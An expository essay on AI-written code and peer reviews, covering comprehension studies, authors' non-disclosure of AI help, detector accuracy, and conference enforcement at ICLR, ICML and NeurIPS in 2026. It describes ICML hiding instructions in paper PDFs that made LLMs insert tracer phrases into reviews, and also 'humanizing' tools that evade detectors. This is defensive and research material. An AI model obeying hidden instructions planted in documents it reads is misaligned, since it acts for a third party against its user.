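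*More Code, Less Understanding?*, by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, tested whether programmers can explain code they wrote with AI. The 69 participants, who were students, researchers and professional developers, each had two programming tasks, such as adding features to a Snake game. They could use any AI tools for one task and none for the other, and had up to 75 minutes for each.

After each task, OpenAI's o1 model wrote as many as nine questions about the code the participant had just produced. Some were about where the program did something, such as adding up the length of each game, and others were about how a part worked or why the participant had chosen a particular approach. The researchers discarded trivial or unclear questions and marked the answers by hand.

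The median score was 100% without AI and 87.5% with it. After allowing for the task, experience and other factors, the researchers estimated that using AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points, with a plausible range of one to 11. But participants got much more done with AI, with a median task completion score of 84 out of 100, compared with 35 without it.

The loss varied widely. Undergraduates averaged 82% with AI and 85% without. The gap was largest when master's students wrote a set of tests from scratch. They averaged 55% on the questions with AI and 93% without, although the two groups together had only about a dozen students. AI also helped more with completing this task than with any other, so students may have had little need to think through the tests themselves. The developer of the 400-line request used a model for the tests too, and may know them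 less well than the function they partly rewrote.

Participants answered right after finishing, with the code in front of them, so the experiment measured understanding. It cannot show what they would remember a month later or whether they could identify the model's lines. It does show that the colleague cannot tell who wrote the code from how well the developer explains it, because most people who used AI could still answer most of the questions, and some who wrote everything themselves could not.

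### Authors who know and do not say

An author may remember that a model wrote the text and still not say so. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to each produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, and GPT-3 wrote the other three. They could edit one of these by up to 30 words, chose another from three options, and could not change the third.

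Participants then posted each card on a website and filled in a blank author field. They later rated whether the text should belong to them or to the AI. They generally felt that the AI-written cards belonged to the AI, even the ones they had edited. Yet for each kind of AI-written card, only six or seven of the 30 participants named the AI as an author, and most put only their own name.

Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect, after the human writers whose work appears under someone else's name. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because participants made and posted the cards in the same session. Some thought there was nothing to declare. One described the AI as "really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say". Others worried that readers would think less of them, and 17 of the 30 thought labelling AI-assisted text should not be compulsory.

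In a second study, 96 people received finished postcards, one supposedly from an AI and one from a human ghostwriter called Sasha. This time they chose the author from a menu that included the AI, Sasha and themselves. For the AI's card, 71 people named the AI, and for Sasha's card, 79 named a human ghostwriter. People's sense of whether the AI's text belonged to them or to the AI correlated only weakly (0.24) with whether they named the AI as its author.

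About 20% of participants named the AI when given a blank field, compared with about 70% when given a menu. The menu probably accounts for much of the difference, but the studies also differed in other ways. For example, participants in the second study had no say in the text, which may have made it easier for them to credit someone else.

Both studies date from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and little depended on who signed a postcard. Authors now face more rules about disclosure, and often have more to lose by admitting that they used AI. If the developer's pull request does not mention AI, the colleague cannot tell whether the developer forgot, saw the model as a tool not worth mentioning, or decided to keep quiet. A form with a specific question about AI could prompt a developer who had not thought to mention it, but would not help if the developer wrongly remembers the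 model's idea as their own.

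## Can detection software separate the parts, and what happened when peer review relied on it?

Organisers of a conference with tens of thousands of reviews cannot ask every reviewer how they used AI, and some of the answers would be wrong. They have therefore tried detectors, programs that estimate from the finished text whether a model wrote it. The best-documented attempts to police AI use in reviews were at ICLR and ICML in 2026.

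### How a detector reaches a verdict

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a program can run a finished review through a model and record how probable each of its words was. The score is the average of the logarithms of those probabilities:

score = (1/n) × [log p(word 1) + log p(word 2) + … + log p(word n)]

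Here n is the number of words, and each p is the probability of a word given the words before it. Models tend to produce probable words, so a high score suggests generated text. If a reviewer writes that a proof "limps", the model likely assigns that word a low probability, which lowers the score.

Other free detectors refine this idea. Fast-DetectGPT compares the words in the text with alternatives that a model might have chosen, and Binoculars compares the probabilities from two related models. All of these methods produce a score, and the user must set the threshold at which the program labels a text AI-generated.

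Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero are neural networks trained on large collections of human and AI-generated text. They label a text "human", "mixed" or "AI". Pangram's newer model, EditLens, estimates how heavily an AI edited a text. Its developers trained it on edited texts for which they had the human originals, so they could measure how much the editing had changed each one. For a real review, EditLens has no original and must estimate the amount of change from the wording alone.

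The wording does not show whether an idea came from a person or a model. A model may produce much the same sentence when it rewrites a person's criticism as when it generates the criticism itself.

A label also usually covers a long stretch of text. Pangram divides long documents into windows and labels each one, but a typical review of about 350 words fits into a single window. The review therefore gets one label even if a person wrote the criticisms and a model wrote the summary. For a full paper, Pangram can report the share of windows that look generated.

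### What detectors make of a polished review

The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate texts that a detector flags. Vendors often measure it on purely human writing, but many conferences allow reviewers to polish their prose with an LLM. The rate may be close to zero for reviews written without an LLM but much higher for polished ones.

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, measured the two separately. They started with 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, which no LLM could have helped to write. They had models produce reviews of the same papers with different amounts of human input, for a total of 50,156 reviews. For the polished versions, the model received only the human review and instructions to improve the grammar and flow while keeping the content. The team discarded any polished version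 more than 25% longer than the original.

The harder half of the test used five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at least four different prompts for each kind of review. The detectors called these shares of the reviews AI-generated:

| Kind of review | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from the paper and the reviewing guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% |
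| Generated with extra reviewing advice in the prompt | 99.3% | 95.8% | 68.2% |
| Generated from a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% |
| Written by a person, polished by a model | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Written by a person | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The commercial detectors are good at recognising fully generated reviews, and Pangram flagged none of the reviews untouched by AI. That result may overstate Pangram's accuracy, since the untouched reviews are old and public and could have been in its training data. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, received over 75,000 reviews in 2025. If reviewers had polished all of them with AI, the 3% error rate for polished reviews would have meant about 2,250 false accusations.

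An honest reviewer's risk of being flagged depends on which model they use to polish their review. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5, 5.3% of those polished by Gemini, and 5.5% of those polished by Qwen, an open-weight model. It flagged none of 100 reviews that the team corrected with Grammarly, a proofreading tool, but labeled 11 of them mixed.

A model asked to polish a review often adds new points if the reviewer attaches the paper, sets a generous word limit or does not tell it to preserve the content. In one case, the reviewer praised the results and asked a question about the training method, but the polished version opened with a recommendation to reject and included a request for additional experiments. Pangram labelled around 20% of reviews polished with such loose prompts as AI-generated. Some of those labels were arguably correct, because the model had added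 judgements that the reviewer never made.

### How many accusations would be wrong

Of the 1,000 reviews that a hypothetical conference receives, 200 are fully generated, 350 are AI-edited and 450 are untouched by AI. A detector with the rates that Saha and colleagues measured for Pangram would flag about 197 of the generated reviews and none of the untouched ones. The number of wrong flags would depend on what kind of editing the 350 reviewers did.

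| How reviewers used AI in the 350 edited reviews | Share flagged | Wrongly flagged as fully generated | Wrong flags as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful polishing | 3.1% | 11 | 5% |
| Polishing with loose instructions | about 20% | 70 | 26% |
| Expanding the reviewer's own main points | 92.6% | 324 | 62% |

Most of a detector's flags could therefore be wrong even if it never flags purely human text. The share of wrong flags also depends on how common generated reviews are. If only 50 reviews were fully generated and the 350 edited ones were carefully polished, 11 of about 60 flags would be wrong, or 18%.

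Whether a detector is wrong to flag a review depends on what the reviewer is accused of. A reviewer who had a model turn four notes into a page broke a rule that allows only polishing, but did not submit a fully generated review. Saha and colleagues count such reviews as violations when they calculate error rates.

Under a total ban on LLMs, polishing a review with one is an offence, but detectors often miss it. Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews as human-written. GPTZero missed only 10.5%, but it also labelled 1% of the reviews written without an LLM as AI-generated.

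Some people try to avoid detection by using a program to "humanize" their text, or make it read as if a person wrote it. In an easier part of the test, humanizing cut the share of fully generated reviews that Pangram labelled AI from 100% to 44.6%, though Pangram labelled another 48.2% mixed. Humanizing can also make an honest reviewer more likely to be flagged. GPTZero flagged 3.0% of polished reviews before humanizing and 65.6% afterwards.

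### More information and more training

Peer review organisers have the paper that the reviewer would have given to the model, a clue that most detection tasks lack. In *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026) used this clue in a method called Anchor, which compares a suspect review with one that a model has written about the same paper. They also tested 18 existing detectors on 788,984 AI-written reviews and matching human ones, covering eight years of submissions to both ICLR and NeurIPS, and concluded that generated text is difficult to identify in an individual review. According to Saha and colleagues, detectors in evaluations of this kind passed as many as 40% of fully generated reviews as human, but newer commercial detectors do much better.

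Saha and colleagues tried the comparison method on mixed reviews, using 45 generated reviews of each paper as references. On average, the more a model had contributed to a review, the more closely the review resembled the references. But the groups overlapped so much that even the best version wrongly flagged 4% of polished reviews and 2% of untouched ones. Giving Fast-DetectGPT the text of the paper under review raised its detection of basic generated reviews from 72.1% to 75.3%, but also raised its false flags on polished reviews from 4.6% to 9.5%.

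One detector trained specifically on peer reviews worked well, but it made more errors on models missing from its training data. It flagged only 1.4% of polished reviews when its training data included every model in the test. Without Qwen in the training data, it flagged 11.5% of the reviews that Qwen had polished. Without a Llama model, it missed up to 14% of the reviews that Llama had written or expanded. Organisers cannot know in advance which models reviewers will use.

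### Code detectors and new models

Code detectors have the same weakness. In *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and colleagues took 14,485 Python functions and 11,913 classes (larger units that group data and functions) from open-source projects. They had four models write code for the same purposes, then trained one detector for each model's functions and another for its classes. The detectors used measurable features of the code, such as its length and the amount of commenting.

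The team reported accuracy as AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen generated function a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.96 for functions by GPT-3.5, and ranged from about 0.68 to 0.83 across functions and classes by Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS. These tests were done under favourable conditions, because each detector was trained on output from the same model it was tested on.

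The detectors do not carry over well from one model to another because models write code differently. The ratio of comments to code was among the three most useful features in seven of the eight detectors, but its importance varied about twentyfold. The features that identified generated functions were almost entirely different from those that identified generated classes. When the team deleted all comments from the generated code, one detector's AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.49, while the other seven did as well as before or better.

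A detector would not help much with the 400-line pull request. Every sample in this test came entirely from a person or entirely from a model, but the developer had rewritten a third of the generated function. Even if a detector correctly labeled the function "AI", the colleague would not know which lines the developer had changed.

### ICLR 2026: a public estimate and a cautious response

In November 2025, ICLR made its reviews public, and many authors complained that models had written the reviews of their papers. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a researcher's commentary, describes a reviewer who objected to "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because a model had failed to read the figures. Another reviewer pasted in a model's answer, including its introductory remarks.

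ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of an LLM and held them responsible for the result. Researchers have since disagreed about what its rules allowed. Saha and colleagues count ICLR among the conferences that let reviewers use LLMs only to polish reviews, but *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) lists it among those that let LLMs write them.

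After a researcher offered a bounty for an analysis, the company that makes Pangram ran its detector on every ICLR paper and review. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that models had fully generated 15,899 reviews and that more than half of all reviews showed some AI involvement. Baumann and colleagues put the total number of reviews at 75,800.

As a control, Emi ran the detector on reviews from ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT. It labeled about one in 1,000 of them as lightly AI-edited, one in 5,000 as moderately edited, one in 10,000 as heavily edited and none as fully generated. This is good evidence that the detector rarely mistakes purely human reviews for generated ones. But because none of the 2022 reviews were AI-edited, the test does not show how often the detector mistakes edited reviews for generated ones.

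Pangram also had a commercial interest in the result. Emi's article announced that EditLens, then available only to selected customers, would become generally available within weeks, and called on conferences "to embrace AI detection". The company did publish its label for every review, so others could examine the labels.

Saha and colleagues argue that the 21% probably includes many reviews of mixed authorship. Their figures suggest that careful polishing does not explain most of the flags, because an error rate of 3.1% would have produced only about 2,350 even if people had written and carefully polished all 75,800 reviews. Reviewers who had a model expand their notes could account for far more, because Pangram labels over 90% of such reviews AI-generated. The practice seems common. In Kim and colleagues' survey of ICML reviewers, 22.8% of those allowed limited LLM use said they had used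 an LLM to turn notes or bullet points into full text. The 21% is therefore better evidence of how many reviews a model had worded than of how many reviewers had handed over their judgement. The estimate also depends on the detector, as one of the two programs described in *Sem-Detect* estimated the share of fully generated reviews at only 5%.

ICLR's organisers responded the day after Emi's article, saying they would use detectors to decide which papers and reviews to examine, and would rely on area chairs and their seniors to identify the bad ones. Reviewers whose work contained false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected without further review.

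According to a retrospective ICLR published in March 2026, the organisers ran two detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs only about those that both had flagged as entirely generated. The area chairs treated the flag as one sign of possible low quality, much like a very short review. The organisers did not want to penalise reviewers who had used an LLM for the writing but made reasonable judgements. They said they would remove reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly reported for poor work, the same penalty as in earlier years.

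Requiring two flags should reduce false accusations, but it is difficult to say by how much. If each detector wrongly flagged 3% of polished reviews and their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag only about one in 1,000. But two detectors may well wrongly flag the same reviews. The organisers did not name the detectors or publish the number of flagged reviews, the number of reviewers they removed, or how often area chairs agreed with the software's flags.

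The organisers were much stricter about invented references in papers, which people can check without establishing who wrote any sentence. Software flagged papers with citations that did not match any known publication, and at least three people examined each flagged paper. The software made many mistakes, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English. The organisers desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed fake reference and let authors appeal.

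NeurIPS went further in 2026 and used a detector to help reject papers. According to Saha and colleagues, its track for position papers, which argue for a view rather than report new results, desk-rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, for substantial AI use. The detector, Pangram, had flagged a large majority of the text windows in these papers, and the organisers also considered authors' declarations and submission patterns. If false flags were independent, a paper that an author had only polished with AI would be unlikely to have most of its windows flagged. But a writing style that triggers one false flag might trigger others throughout the paper, and nobody has measured how often this happens.

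### ICML 2026: hidden phrases instead of a detector

ICML called its ban on LLMs the conservative policy and its rule allowing limited use the permissive policy. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain how the organisers enforced the ban without a text detector.

They hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that a person would not see but an LLM would read. The instruction was to include two phrases in the review, chosen at random for that paper from a list of 170,000. If both phrases appeared, the reviewer had almost certainly given the paper to an LLM and copied from its answer. Someone then checked each flagged review by hand, because the reviewer might only have noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

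The organisers estimated a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban. This method is far safer than a text detector because an honest reviewer is extremely unlikely to use both phrases by accident, even if their prose sounds like a model's.

ICML's organisers caught 506 reviewers who had written 795 reviews that broke the rule, and deleted those reviews. They removed 51 of the reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews broke the rule. Of those caught, 398 were reviewing because ICML required it in return for submitting their own papers, and the organisers desk-rejected the 497 papers linked to these reviewers. Some area chairs then had to find new reviewers, and some papers that already had a full set of reviews were thrown out. Agarwal and colleagues stressed that they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

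The method catches only careless copying, since a reviewer can remove the instruction or rewrite the answer. A model can also ignore the instruction, although most models obeyed it more than 80% of the time in tests. The technique was publicly known for almost the whole review period.

The hidden phrases caught about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy, but other measures suggest that far more reviewers broke the ban. In Kim and colleagues' anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under that policy admitted using an LLM. In a sample of reviews by people randomly assigned to the ban, Pangram classified only 48.2% as human-written. Some of the rest may have been legitimate, since the ban allowed spelling and grammar checkers and Pangram sometimes classifies reviews edited with them as mixed. But Pangram very rarely flags text written without AI, so the sample still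 suggests widespread violations.

ICML's hidden phrases, like most of its other evidence, do not show which parts of a review came from an LLM. Two planted phrases prove that a model supplied some of the text, but they do not show whether it also supplied the criticisms or the score. This proof was enough to enforce a rule against any use of LLMs, but a rule that allows polishing would need evidence of what the model had contributed.

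The critics of detectors also have some stake in the question. Nihar Shah, who helped develop the hidden-phrase method, was ICML's scientific integrity chair and one of Saha's co-authors. Their data and Pangram's labels are public.

### How AI-written reviews differ

Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement were longer and gave higher scores. He argued that if reviewers had used AI only to reword their opinions, the scores would have been the same, so they must have used it to judge the papers too. But lenient reviewers may be more likely to use AI, or AI users may have received better papers.

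Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, addressed the second possibility by comparing reviews of the same paper. Their method uses word frequencies to estimate how much of a text a model wrote, and they counted a review as LLM-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, LLM-assisted reviews scored ordinary papers about 0.25 points higher than human reviews did on a scale from 1 to 10, and scored LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher.

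After accounting for paper quality, Sharma and colleagues concluded that this pattern arose because LLM-assisted reviews were more generous to weak papers in general and more of the LLM-assisted papers were weak, not because models favoured writing like their own. They also had models write complete reviews, but the scores for good and bad papers were too similar to be much use for telling them apart. Reviewers who used an LLM but stayed involved were much less prone to this.

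The size of the bias varies by model. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution". So did 21 of 50 by Qwen, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people.

AI-written reviews are also more alike than other reviews. Baumann and colleagues converted the text of the ICLR 2026 reviews into numerical representations of their content and style, then compared reviews of different papers. Fully AI-generated reviews had an average similarity of 0.486, against 0.467 for the rest, a small but consistent difference. The difference was larger when they had purpose-built AI reviewers assess 60 of the papers. One of these reviewers, based on a Claude model, used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 21.7% of the papers. The most common phrases in the conference's own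 reviews each appeared for fewer than 1%.

Similar reviews are less useful because a second reviewer should notice what the first one missed. The AI reviewers were also easy to influence. When the team had an LLM rewrite papers without improving the science, the papers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average.

Yet many people find openly AI-written reviews helpful. In 2026, AAAI, a large AI conference, provided them alongside human reviews, using a system that could search the web and run code. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and chairs, who preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Baumann and colleagues put the number at six of nine criteria, but report that respondents also thought the AI reviews more likely than human reviews to overstate minor problems and contain technical errors.

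People chose whether to answer the survey, and their preferences do not show which reviews were correct. AAAI's system was also more elaborate than a reviewer pasting a paper into a chatbot, so we can infer little from its results about the ICLR reviews that authors complained about.

### Whether they changed decisions

Baumann and colleagues tested how well review scores predicted acceptance for 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that each had at least one review Pangram labeled fully generated and at least one it did not. The average score from the reviews not labeled fully generated had an AUC of 0.822, meaning that an accepted paper outranked a rejected one about 82% of the time. The AUC for the reviews labeled fully generated was 0.710.

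This may mean that area chairs found the generated reviews less convincing, but there are other explanations. Only about a fifth of all reviews were in the generated group, so most of these papers probably had more scores from the other group, and an average of more scores is more reliable. ICLR had also told area chairs which reviews both of its detectors had flagged, so the chairs may have given those scores less weight.

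Sharma and colleagues found that when papers had the same reviewer scores, area chairs whose meta-reviews showed LLM assistance recommended acceptance more often than other chairs. Meta-reviews that the team generated entirely with a model were harsher than human ones, so the chairs were probably not just copying the model's decision. The team could not establish whether using an LLM made chairs more likely to recommend acceptance.

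Kim and colleagues ran an experiment that avoids many of these problems. Among ICML papers whose authors accepted either policy, they randomly moved 1,686 to the conservative policy and left 15,191 under the permissive one. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the conservative policy and 26.5% under the permissive one, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly better. Much of that advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for review length.

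A second comparison covered 940 papers that had reviews from both groups, with reviewers randomly assigned to a policy. The two groups' scores differed by only 0.002 points. Allowing limited LLM use therefore had little or no effect on ICML's overall results.

The effect of AI on an individual review could still be larger, because many reviewers ignored the ban and some with permission did not use an LLM. Among sampled reviews, Pangram classified 58.8% as human-written for papers moved to the conservative policy and 37.0% for papers under the permissive one. The policy therefore changed how about one review in five was written, and averaging over all reviews would dilute any effect on those. By a rough calculation from the published figures, scores in the affected reviews could have risen by up to about a quarter of a point. The smaller effect that Sharma and colleagues found for ordinary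 papers would fit within that limit. The experiment did not test fully generated reviews, which neither policy allowed.

A small change in one score can matter to a paper near the cutoff. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) looked at papers that one reviewer had scored well below the others. ICLR accepted 53% of these papers when that reviewer later raised the score, compared with 19% when the reviewer did not. The submitting authors' answers may have persuaded both the reviewer and the area chair, so the higher score may not have caused the acceptance.

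Chance also plays a large part in who reviews a paper. In a simulation based on the 2026 scores, Arbuzov and colleagues found that a new set of reviewers would accept only 52% of the same papers. This makes it very difficult to show that any particular paper was rejected because of a generated review.

The commentary on ICLR describes a promising paper whose authors withdrew it before a decision, after two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram labelled 100% AI-generated. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers from ICLR 2026, and nobody has established how many they withdrew because of an AI-written review.

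## Do reviewers miss more errors when they do not know the source?

Readers, authors and detectors all have trouble identifying which parts of a mixed work the AI wrote. This hinders error-finding only if reviewers would catch more errors when they knew who wrote each part. Knowing could help them decide where to look, or change how hard they look and what they look for.

### Dividing two hours between two parts

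A simple attention model shows how much a reviewer could gain from knowing which parts an AI wrote. Suppose the reviewer has two hours to review a pull request with two parts of equal length. An AI wrote one part, which has six defects on average, and the developer wrote the other, which has two. Assume the chance of missing any particular defect is e^(−t) after t hours on the part that contains it. That chance is 37% after one hour and 14% after two, so the second hour on a part turns up fewer defects than the first.

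If the colleague spends t hours on the generated part and the remaining 2 − t hours on the developer's part, the expected number of missed defects is:

missed = 6 × e^(−t) + 2 × e^(−(2 − t))

This number is smallest when t is about 1.55. Each part then has about 1.27 undiscovered defects, so moving a minute from one part to the other would gain nothing. The table compares this split with two others and covers a pull request in which each part has four defects.

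| Hours on the generated part | Hours on the developer's part | Missed if the parts hold 6 and 2 | Missed if each part holds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| 1.55 | 0.45 | 2.55 | 3.40 |
| 0.45 | 1.55 | 4.25 | 3.40 |

A reviewer who knows which code is generated, and that it has three times as many defects, misses 13% fewer defects than one who divides review time equally between the two sources. If both sources make mistakes at the same rate, knowing the source doesn't help. In that case, a reviewer who wrongly distrusts the generated code and spends most of the time on it misses more defects than one who ignores the source.

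Guessing the source is a poor way to decide how to divide review time. When one part has six defects and the other has two, giving more time to the right part catches about 0.4 more defects than an equal split, while giving more time to the wrong part catches about 1.3 fewer. A reviewer who commits to this uneven split must guess right 77% of the time to match an equal split, but the developers Xu and colleagues tested were right about half the time. A less certain reviewer could shift less time, which reduces both the possible gain and the possible loss.

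The colleague could also make the same saving without knowing the source, by spending 17 more minutes on the review and dividing the time equally.

For other defect rates, the best split misses 2√r/(1 + r) times as many defects as an equal split, where r is the number of defects in one part divided by the number in the other. This ratio is 0.87 when r is 3 and 0.98 when r is 1.5, so knowing the source helps much only when one source is much worse than the other.

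*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) disputes the model's assumption that defects from both sources are equally easy to find. People make mistakes for many reasons, such as a lapse of attention or a misapplied rule, and a reviewer who thinks differently may notice them. A language model produces statistically likely code, so its faults tend to look plausible. Spinellis adds that people trust automated systems too readily and overestimate how well they understand what they read. The paper draws on psychology and offers no new measurements of code review.

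Even if he is right, reviewers should not necessarily spend longer on generated code. Suppose each part holds four defects, and those in the generated part take twice as long to find. A reviewer with only two hours would find the most defects by spending 52 minutes on the generated part and 68 on the developer's part, because the easier defects turn up faster. The colleague would gain more from a better way of finding the hard ones.

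### Google's data on AI and human code

To use the attention model on real code, a reviewer needs to know how often each source makes mistakes. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) has unusually detailed data on this. The Google researchers analysed 3.52 million code changes that developers submitted between April 2025 and April 2026, and concentrated on 10.46 million lines of C++ when studying errors.

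As developers worked, the company's tools recorded whether each changed byte (roughly one character) came from a person or an AI feature. The AI features ranged from line completion to agents that wrote whole changes. Tran and colleagues then calculated the AI share of every line. If AI supplied 60 of a line's 80 bytes, the AI share is 0.75, and a warning about that line counts as 0.75 of a warning for AI code and 0.25 for human code.

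This method avoids forcing mixed lines into one category, but it cannot show who caused a particular error. If a developer introduces a bug by changing one symbol in a generated line, the method still assigns most of the blame to the AI. Splitting blame this way tends to make the two sources look more alike than they are.

The warnings came from static analysis software, which looks for known problems in code without running it. The table shows the ratio of warnings per thousand lines in AI code to warnings per thousand lines in human code, for the five broad groups and some of the specific types within them.

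| Kind of warning | AI rate divided by human rate |
|---|---|
| **Efficiency and use of resources** | 1.23 |
| Needless copying and memory use | 1.39 |
| **Maintainability and readability** | 1.08 |
| Poorly organised links between files | 1.15 |
| **Outdated language features and functions** | 1.04 |
| **Correctness and safety** | 0.94 |
| Errors in handling and converting numbers | 1.25 |
| Misused functions and invalid calls | 0.93 |
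| Use of data at the wrong time or by the wrong owner | 0.71 |
| **Company policy and portability** | 0.92 |

In the categories where AI code did worse, needless copying and poorly organised links between files made up 82% of the total excess. Code with either problem can still give the right answers. AI code had slightly fewer warnings per line about correctness and safety, which reviewers probably worry about most.

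In the attention model, differences this small barely change how many problems reviewers miss. If eight copying problems were divided between two parts in the ratio 1.39 to 1, the best split of attention would reduce the number missed from 2.94 to 2.90. For correctness and safety as a whole, the reduction would be less than 0.01.

Knowing the source may help reviewers decide what to look for. AI code used about twice as many loops as human code and relied less on shared libraries of ready-made functions. A reviewer who knows that a model wrote a function could check whether the company already has a faster one that does the same thing.

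Tran and colleagues counted warnings in the version that developers finally submitted, so their figures leave out problems that reviewers had already caught. They also left most tests out of the comparison, so the colleague cannot use the results to judge how trustworthy the tests in the 400-line pull request are.

### More comments, fewer reverts

Tran and colleagues also followed changes through review and into use. AI-generated changes had 1.92 times as many blocking threads (comments that the author must resolve before submitting the change) as human-written ones. They had 1.39 times as many comments overall, went through 1.24 times as many rounds of review and took 1.19 times as long to merge. Build failures, in which the program cannot be assembled from its code, were about 1.3 times as common. But developers later undid AI-generated changes only about 0.9 times as often.

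One possible explanation for the ratios is that AI makes more mistakes and reviewers catch them. Tran and colleagues favour a version of this, in which people and automatic checks catch the fatal errors before or soon after release. The ratios would also fit other explanations.

The size of the changes is one alternative explanation. The median AI-generated C++ change affected 89 lines in three files, compared with 33 lines in two files for human-written changes. It also contained a higher proportion of new code. A larger change gives reviewers more to comment on, whoever wrote it, and the ratios for comments and blocking threads are not adjusted for size.

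Developers also chose when to use AI. They may have used it for routine work that was unlikely to cause a serious failure, which would lower the revert rate even if reviewers caught nothing.

The work developers chose to give AI probably also changed during the year. AI's share of new code in the company's major languages rose from 28.99% in April 2025 to 68.62% in March 2026. The early AI code came from keen adopters using older tools. By the end of that period, the code people still wrote themselves may have been the work they thought least suitable for AI. Comparing changes of similar size from the same month and department does not fully account for why a developer used AI on one task and not another. Tran and colleagues accept that their adjustments do not show what AI caused.

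A small experiment in the same study held the task constant. The team took 50 C++ functions that each had at least one efficiency warning, deleted the code inside them and asked a coding agent to rewrite it. The new versions averaged 1.26 warnings, compared with 1.28 for the originals. When the agent also received feedback about the specific problems to avoid, the average fell to 1.12. The team had picked originals with known problems, so the comparison probably favors the agent. But the effect of the feedback suggests that what reviewers learn about AI's typical mistakes can go out of date when someone changes the agent's instructions.

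A low revert rate is also a poor measure of errors that do slow, lasting harm. Over the year, the computing cost of functions written mostly by AI grew to about 1.31 times its starting level, and their memory use grew to 1.36 times. For functions written mostly by people, both grew to 1.25 times.

Tran and colleagues found no clear link between the length of a review, or its number of rounds, and whether inefficient code survived it. Review time includes waiting, so it is a poor measure of attention. Still, the result casts doubt on the attention model's assumption that reviewers always find more defects when they spend more time. A reviewer who does not know that a faster library function exists may never notice the problem, however long they look.

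### Experiments that told reviewers the source

The Google study did not compare reviewers who knew the source with reviewers who did not. Several experiments have made that comparison or a similar one.

Telling developers that AI wrote the code seemed to help in an experiment with 28 of them. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) recruited the developers from a university, and most were students. They had 20 minutes for each of three Java programs to find and repair faults in sections written by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, which they could also use themselves. The researchers told 14 of them at the start that Copilot had written the code. Of the other 14, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised this.

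The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs and the uninformed group 44.6% (p = 0.042). The informed group did better on eight of the 12 bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. They also reported more effort, and an eye tracker recorded 254 seconds of steady gaze per program, compared with 207 for the uninformed group. They also seemed to search the code and use Copilot more often, but the evidence for these differences was weaker.

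Copilot had written all the code that participants had to check, so the information could not help them choose between human and AI parts and could only change how they worked. If looking longer helped as much as it does in the attention model, the extra gaze time would have raised the success rate from 44.6% to about 52%, which is roughly half of the gap between the groups. The rest could have come from using Copilot more, from knowing what kind of mistake to expect, or from chance. With 14 people in each group, a few unusually good participants could have made much of the difference.

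*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), a much larger experiment with 385 participants, found that labeling the source of a revision as a person or an AI had no detectable effect on how often people accepted wrong revisions or rejected right ones. Participants reviewed a set of changes that included a proposed revision, which they had to accept or reject. The researchers varied the label, whether the revision was right or wrong, and whether the code was simple or complex. People accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex, which reviewers can see without knowing who wrote it.

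Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, measured where reviewers looked. Their 32 participants, practitioners from 20 organisations, each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written the original code before AI coding tools became common. The researchers added faults to it and labelled some sections as the work of a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI. Each section carried the label for some participants and not for others, so any difference had to come from the label or chance.

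Participants looked longer at labelled code, especially when it was complex. They spent about five extra seconds on a six-line section that normally took 15 seconds, and about 15 extra seconds, or 60% more, on a 25-line section. The label made little difference for very short sections.

Many participants said they reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements did not show this. Short eye jumps between pauses suggest close reading and long ones suggest skimming, and the jumps were the same length with and without the label. The researchers did not measure how many of the planted faults people found, so we don't know whether the extra seconds helped.

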